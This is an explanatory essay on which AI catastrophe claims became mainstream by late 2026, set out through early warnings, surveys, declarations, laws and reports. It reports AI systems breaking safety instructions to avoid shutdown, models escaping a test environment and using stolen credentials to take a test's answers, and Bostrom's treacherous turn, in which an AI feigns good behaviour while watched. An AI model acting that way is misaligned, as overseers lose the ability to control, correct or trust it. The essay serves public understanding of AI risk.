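# Which AI risk claims became mainstream and which stayed fringe

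## What did the early warnings claim, and what counts as mainstream?

Mathematicians first warned in the 1950s and 1960s that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. From about 2000, a small group of philosophers and independent researchers developed these warnings into detailed arguments, which many prominent AI researchers dismissed for years. In the 2020s, the heads of leading AI companies, Nobel laureates and governments began to describe catastrophe from AI as a serious possibility, though most of them accepted milder claims than the early writers had made.

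The strong claims among the early warnings were that AI systems could improve themselves very rapidly, that one actor could gain decisive power over all others as a result, and that humanity would almost certainly die. Institutions first accepted a weak claim, that advanced AI carries a real chance of catastrophe and that reducing this chance deserves priority. A person can accept the weak claim and reject all the strong ones. Which claims had won acceptance by December 2026, from whom and in what form? People who once dismissed the whole subject now take part of it seriously, which can make the early authors seem right about the rest. Does acceptance of the weak claim give any reason to believe the strong ones?

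Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the story to explain how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants from a machine. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

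Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, although a catastrophe that kills a million people would still leave humanity in charge of its future. They also distinguish two routes to disaster. A person might misuse AI, for instance to design a deadly pathogen, or an AI system might escape human control and pursue its own goals. The strong claims mostly concern AI that escapes control, so a government that worries only about AI-assisted bioweapons has accepted none of them.

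### The original statements

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early warnings. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could far surpass people. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It would design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

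The process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, is now called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Good did not estimate the speed. He wrongly thought the machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good left open whether an intelligence explosion would lead to utopia or to extermination, and said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His best-known line calls such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The original sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell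 people how to keep it under control. Later writers usually drop this condition, as a Gizmodo article pointed out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), made the claim more specific. In 2008 he thought it likely that AI capability would at some point rise over weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and inside one system, leaving everything else on Earth far behind. The slang for this is "foom". *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

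The economist Robin Hanson was the best-known critic of this picture. In a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he argued that farming and industry had each raised the growth rate of the world economy enormously, yet the places that had them first gained only a modest advantage, because others copied them and they needed a large economy around them to build things. But Hanson also granted at the outset that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the danger, though he disagreed about how likely it was. On a generous reading, he already held something close to the weak claim years before any government did.

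*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that Yudkowsky's institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Hanson could have accepted that aim, because a person can share it without thinking the catastrophe likely.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim about power its standard form. His *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He argued that whether the leading project gains one depends heavily on the takeoff, the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. To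 judge how large a lead is realistic, Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites. The follower lagged by about one to sixty months, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

The cases in between are less obvious. In one that Bostrom worked through, a six-month lead, unremarkable by Cold War standards, becomes decisive. The takeoff takes a year, and nine months in, the leader's system reaches what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Growth then speeds up, and three months later the system is a strong superintelligence. By then the rival is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover.

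Bostrom's argument for catastrophe starts from that advantage, since whatever holds it can shape the future alone. His second step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as calculating the digits of pi. The third is instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and remove threats. Humans may be threats, and they are made of atoms the system could use. Testing the system first would not establish that it is safe, because a misaligned AI has reason to behave well while it is weak and under observation, then strike once nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He concludes only that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

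Eight years later Yudkowsky dropped the hedge in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's). He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people if it could prevent anyone else from building a lethal one, which was the one large task he thought necessary. He thought that, on the present course, even a significant chance of anyone surviving was out of reach.

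Yudkowsky's main reason was that humanity must succeed on what he called the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a misaligned system above a certain level of capability would kill the people who could have learned from it. Evidence from weaker systems helps only partly, since some problems first appear at dangerous levels of capability. He still thought the task was possible in principle, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

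Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, put the same view into the title of their 2025 book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, called the title "rather self-explanatory" once one knows that "it" means sufficiently powerful AI. This is the claim of near-certain doom, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will almost surely kill everyone. The claim is conditional, so a person who believes it can still expect humanity to survive if they also expect the world to stop development in time.

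### Four parts that come apart

Each of these claims combines answers to four questions: how likely the event is, how fast it would happen, who would gain power, and how bad the outcome would be. The early warnings differed considerably on these questions.

| Claim | How likely | How fast | Who gains power | How bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good, 1959 and 1965) | More probable than not before 2000 | No figure | Left open | Utopia or extermination |
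| Fast local self-improvement (Yudkowsky, 2008) | Likely | Weeks or hours | One AI system | Depends on the system's goals |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom, 2014) | The first superintelligence "might well" gain one | A fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one | The leading project or its AI | Existential catastrophe a plausible default |
| Near-certain doom (Yudkowsky, 2022) | Almost sure with present methods | Perhaps too fast for people to react | The AI system | Everyone dies |

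The claim of near-certain doom becomes moderate if its probability drops to 10%, even if the speed, the machine takeover and the death of everyone stay the same. A cautious official could publicly defend the view that AI might kill everyone and so the risk deserves priority. At 10%, a company can also argue that it should build the technology carefully before somebody careless does, but if doom is nearly certain, care with present methods makes no difference and the only sensible policy is not to build. The short public statement of 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority gave no probability, so people could sign it with either number in mind.

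A person can accept the parts separately, but they support one another. The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the comments on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast progress would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Without such fast progress, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project with only a modest fraction of the world's output.

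Tom Adamczewski, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, found the same dependence throughout *Superintelligence*. Adamczewski argued that the decisive advantage, the treacherous turn and the impossibility of solving alignment by trial and error all depend on the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. Christiano and Grace later dropped that assumption but still worried about misalignment. In their version, AI systems spread gradually through the economy and human values slowly lose their influence. This slower change also made the severity uncertain, because Adamczewski could not tell whether they would call the outcome existential.

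### Accepted by whom, and how far

"Mainstream" is similarly loose. AI researchers, the companies that build the systems, governments and the general public may disagree, so a claim can be mainstream with only some of them. Acceptance also comes in degrees. A group may acknowledge that a claim is possible, give it a credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) high enough to affect decisions, think it likely, or act on it through law or spending. Acting on a claim does not prove high credence, since governments pay for defences against asteroid strikes that they consider very improbable. The public may also think a disaster likely for years without governments passing any law to address it.

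By this standard, the people who gave the early warnings were less isolated than they sometimes felt. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question about intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports this result from a brief mention in Michie's writing that gives no exact figures.

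Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey of their own in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people replied. They asked separately about speed and severity, but not about who would gain power. Both times, they had respondents assume that machines able to do most human jobs would exist at some point. Among the most-cited AI authors, the median chance of superintelligence was 5% within two years of that point and 50% within thirty years. Their average probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, described on the form as existential catastrophe, was 8%. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15% for two years, 90% for thirty years and 24% for an extremely bad outcome.

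The figures need some caution. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and an average of 8% can come from a few very high estimates and many zeros. The conference group knew Bostrom and Müller as organisers or hosts. Still, it is hard to call extinction from AI simply a fringe idea among researchers in 2013, since the most-cited authors who replied gave it, on average, a low but real probability.

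Two years after the survey, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey, because a researcher can find a scenario implausible and still give it a few per cent when asked for a probability.

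The sentence "AI risk went mainstream" is therefore too vague to be true or false without specifying which group accepted which claim, and to what degree. It could mean that the public worries about AI in opinion polls, that researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, or that a government pays for tests of whether chatbots help people make weapons. Hanson could have agreed with all three in 2011 and still voted against Yudkowsky.

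## What have governments, companies and scientific bodies endorsed?

A signed text is better evidence of acceptance than a speech or an opinion poll, because particular people or governments have put their names to fixed wording. Ten texts from May 2023 to November 2026 contain most of what institutions have formally agreed about catastrophic risk from AI. Some are much more binding than others. California can fine a company that breaks its AI safety law, but a head of government who fails to honor a signed declaration usually risks only embarrassment.

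Most of the texts also mix claims about the world with requests. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can still sign one because it includes a request for more testing, so a long list of signatories may be weak evidence of what they believe.

### Extinction in one sentence, catastrophe in a declaration

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it. So did several Chinese academics and the heads of the leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

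The sentence is a recommendation that implies only one claim about the world, that a risk of extinction exists. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not indicate who would gain power.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence.

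A letter from two months earlier shows how a longer list of demands could reduce support. In it, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. As *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* recounts, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported that letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. The statement on extinction described a worse danger but asked for no restrictions, and the company leaders signed it. They seem to have objected more to the request for a pause than to the word "extinction".

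Governments produced their first joint text that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning misalignment. They were concerned partly because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict.

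The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt national policies suited to them, and meet again. The declaration contains no probability estimates and does not mention superintelligence, recursive self-improvement or extinction.

The British hosts knew the stronger wording. A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech, then added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk right now. Twenty-eight governments probably found it easier to agree on the vaguer word "catastrophic".

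The Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley Declaration, both published in 2023, left the likelihood of harm open. The statement named the worst possible outcome, while the declaration named a milder one. Most official texts since then have followed the declaration.

### Promises, a code and a law

Six months later, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

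These Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain almost no claims about how likely or how bad the risks are, and the companies choose the thresholds themselves. But a promise not to build something is pointless unless the company thinks it might one day be able to build it, so in that limited sense the sixteen companies accepted that their own products could become too dangerous to build.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific in a separate statement at the same summit. They said severe risks could come from AI that evades human oversight through manipulation and deception, or that copies and adapts itself without human permission. The United States signed this statement, but China did not.

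The recitals of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, repeat the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control. They also mention models that copy themselves or train other models.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turned this concern into a procedure. Independent experts, including Bengio, wrote the code after consulting more than a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

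Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess four risks from their most capable models: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking, self-improvement, and models creating or improving other AI models on their own as possible causes of a loss of control.

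Much of this list resembles the concerns in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Companies that sign must look for these tendencies in their models, but they need not believe that any of them is likely or that self-improvement would be fast. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

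California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires the model to have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

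An airliner crash can kill several times as many people as SB 53 requires for an incident to count as catastrophic. A legislator could therefore vote for the bill, including the part about AI that evades control, while thinking that human extinction from AI is science fiction.

The law mostly requires transparency. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. They must also assess the risks from models they use only internally. This provision matters for recursive self-improvement because a company would probably use an AI system to speed up its own research before selling it.

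A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener built the new bill around it.

### Two scientific reports

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a series of reports on the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026. According to the report, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, so nominating an adviser did not amount to endorsing the findings.

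That freedom let the writers report, as the diplomats had not, that some experts take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously. They also reported that experts disagree greatly about how likely a loss of control is. They judged that the AI systems of the time could not yet cause one but were improving in relevant ways. The writers considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue as before or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research.

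In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 scientists and other experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities.

The panel thought this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. To avoid being shut down, some systems had already violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests. The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as developers give them more freedom to act.

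The report's passages on AI research come closer to the strong claims. AI developers reportedly used AI to write 75% of their new code. The panel described this as a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up progress. It argued that the loop also makes a loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control. The report's list of possible long-term developments includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology", without further qualification or dates.

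The panel's concern about power was how people might use AI. It warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture, in which an authoritarian government or group takes hold of the technology and uses it to escape democratic accountability. This is a much weaker claim than one of decisive strategic advantage. The panel could hardly have discussed the strongest version anyway, because the General Assembly excluded military matters from the panel's mandate.

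The report does not mention human extinction, though the subject came up at the launch. In the United Nations (2026) press release, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Bengio, the other co-chair, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa, like Sunak in 2023, went further in her own remarks than the joint text did.

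According to its disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The report does not express the views of the UN or of any government.

### Employees ask for a brake

Unlike the earlier texts, *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is mainly about speed. The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress, but that there was "a real risk" that development would rapidly accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

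Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

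The timing probably helped. As Nolan reported, OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. The models then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and take the test's answers.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. More than a fifth were anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signers on his blog a few days later (Willison). The number then levelled off, and in September Fortune (2026) still reported more than 1,300.

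One estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the signers at about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise this statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the language. OpenAI therefore helped to describe the proposed tools that would one day restrain it.

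Mowshowitz, who did not help draft the statement, thought three choices had made it possible to attract so many signatories. The statement calls for preparation but does not demand that anyone use the tools now. It uses the word "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "stop". It also does not specify how bad the outcome could be.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went through the same text clause by clause and called it soft-pedalling. The opening sentence says only that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and experts who put it above 90%. He also found the phrase "address emerging risks" ambiguous, because an ordinary reader would think of models that break into other companies' computers, while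 a signer might be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He agreed that the ambiguity was intentional and considered it the right choice.

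The signers' comments show that the wording left room for different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and said that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, The Decoder reported, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that the companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

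### Governments ask for control

Eight weeks after the employees' statement, a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 21 September it listed leaders or ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. Norway's prime minister was listed first. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

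The leaders of 2026 began by saying that capable AI systems had already circumvented safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, whereas Bletchley's signatories could only write about potential harm. However, the 2026 leaders were more careful about the future. They wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and did not use the word "catastrophic". They attributed concern about speed to leading scientists and executives, who they said were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage risks.

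The firmest sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." To that end, they wanted companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders who think humans could lose control of AI have good reason to sign this, and so do leaders who are worried mainly about hackers.

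A year earlier, more than 300 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and several former heads of state, had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to ban everywhere. Its organisers explained why such texts tend to keep to what everyone can accept. They called red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They did not endorse any particular red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

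The most recent of the ten texts came out of talks that President Emmanuel Macron of France held in Paris in November 2026. About fifty people took part, in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those who had signed on 9 November. They were the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, four civil society groups, and ten companies. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

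France was the only new country. The other five governments had supported the call in September, and fifteen of the call's twenty supporting countries had not signed in Paris by that date. Both texts remained open to others.

The Paris declaration has few signatories, but its precision partly makes up for that. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They listed misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Heads of government had not used the word "misalignment" at Bletchley or in the September call. The signatories did not list extinction or an intelligence explosion.

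The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to accept independent third-party evaluation. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA, which had helped organise the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

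### The United States and China

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the ten texts that both the American and Chinese governments signed. The absence of one or both from the other nine is a serious gap, because the two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems.

The United States has declined to back some international AI initiatives that China supported. At another Paris summit, in February 2025, China signed a statement in favour of open and ethical AI, while the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China also supported the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which the United States declined to back, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. When the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. The panel still includes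 two American and two Chinese members, who serve in a personal capacity.

Neither the United States nor China had signed the September call when Stanciuc checked the list on 22 September. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. The six governments that signed in Paris on 9 November did not include the United States or China.

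A government that does not sign a statement may still act on the subject. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted several of the most capable American models. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. According to Axios, Altman also said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. Washington did more that summer than most of the governments that signed in September, even though it had endorsed less. Its restrictions show concern about what the models could do, but not whether officials feared hackers, foreign rivals or a loss of control.

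### The texts against the four parts of a claim

The table compares the ten texts on the four questions from the early warnings: likelihood, speed, power and severity. "Open" means the signatories or writers took no position. The entries cover only the texts' claims about the world, not their requests. None of the ten contains a numerical probability of catastrophe or a prediction that a single actor will dominate all others.

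| Text | How likely | How fast | Who gains power | How bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement (May 2023) | A risk exists | Open | Open | Extinction |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | There is "potential" for harm | Change is rapid and uncertain | Open, though humans may have problems of control | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Open | Open | Open | Severe risks, possibly intolerable ones |
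| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Companies assess it for each model | Self-improvement is a possible cause of loss of control, at no stated speed | Humans may lose control of a model | Loss of control and large-scale misuse |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | "Foreseeable and material" | Open | A model may evade its developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
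| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Experts disagree greatly | Progress may stall, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030 | AI may operate outside anyone's control | Up to extinction, in the view of some experts |
| UN panel's preliminary report (July 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes "may" follow | Some forecasters expect AI research to speed itself up | A few firms and countries, or AI agents that escape control | Catastrophic outcomes |
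| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | "A real risk" | Development may rapidly accelerate | Humans may lose control of AI systems | Open beyond loss of control |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026) | Serious risks exist without proper management | Development could outpace risk management, as scientists and executives warn | Open | Serious risks to safety and security |
| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Open | Capabilities are advancing, at no stated speed | Humans may lose control of AI systems | Dangerous misuse and loss of control |

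## Did rapid recursive self-improvement become mainstream?

The feedback loop in the UN panel's report and the runaway acceleration in the employees' statement both resemble a claim that Yudkowsky defended on a blog in 2008. His claim was much more specific about how fast an AI would improve itself and how far ahead of everyone else it would get.

### One AI, in about a week

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over the claim for several weeks on a blog they shared. Thousands of readers followed the exchange, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later reprinted the posts.

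Hanson was attacking the claim that a single AI would grow within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this would require its capability to double about sixty times. He wrote that hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would expect this.

Yudkowsky replied that the figure sounded wrong for one week. He pictured people working for some years to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build machines atom by atom. On 11 December he conceded more, writing that his core argument did not depend on the explosion taking a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly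 unheard of.

He was therefore more flexible about speed than the word "foom" suggests, but he kept the idea that one project would leave everybody else behind. He noted that Hanson objected to this idea, whereas most critics objected to the speed.

Yudkowsky reasoned that people had invented farming, writing and science with much the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would also improve its ability to invent. He compared this to using the interest from a bond to buy more bonds, so that each year's interest is larger than the last. If the investor spends the interest instead, it stays the same every year.

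*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that recursive self-improvement should either peter out quickly or explode. Yudkowsky thought smooth, moderate growth was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A pile of uranium behaves similarly. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, and runs away if each releases slightly more. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could give a numerical prediction of an explosion's course. A commenter objected that his equation allowed any growth rate, with no sharp line between slow and fast, and asked why he did not estimate the rate.

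Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best ones secret until it can take over most industries. He thought no investor would believe the business plan, although the engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s, when he set up a team to build computer tools that would help the team build better ones. The team invented the mouse and demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext years before anyone else used them. Then Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

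Hanson later made the same argument about minds and cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to design one that outcompetes New York, he argued, because a city works well when people get countless details right. A commentator at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would arrive gradually and in many places, and found reasons "to yawn" at the subject.

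That same year Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the returns to investment in intelligence. He announced it in *New report*, where he hoped that economists would take up the open problems, and several eventually did.

### An equation for the feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) treated rapid recursive self-improvement as an urgent matter for governments. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the economist Anton Korinek. They cite I. J. Good and Alan Turing for the basic idea, but not Yudkowsky.

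They concentrate on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Better chips also speed up AI research, but they take years to produce, while a company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one almost immediately.

Companies could also run many copies of an AI researcher at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that a system with expert-level research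 skills would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

Whether all this labour would make progress accelerate depends on how much harder the research becomes as it advances. Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

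While humans do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies hire people. After full automation, software supplies the labour. If software efficiency (A) doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research labour (E) doubles too. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

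The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the extra labour, and each doubling of quality takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and quality doubles at regular intervals. If r is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

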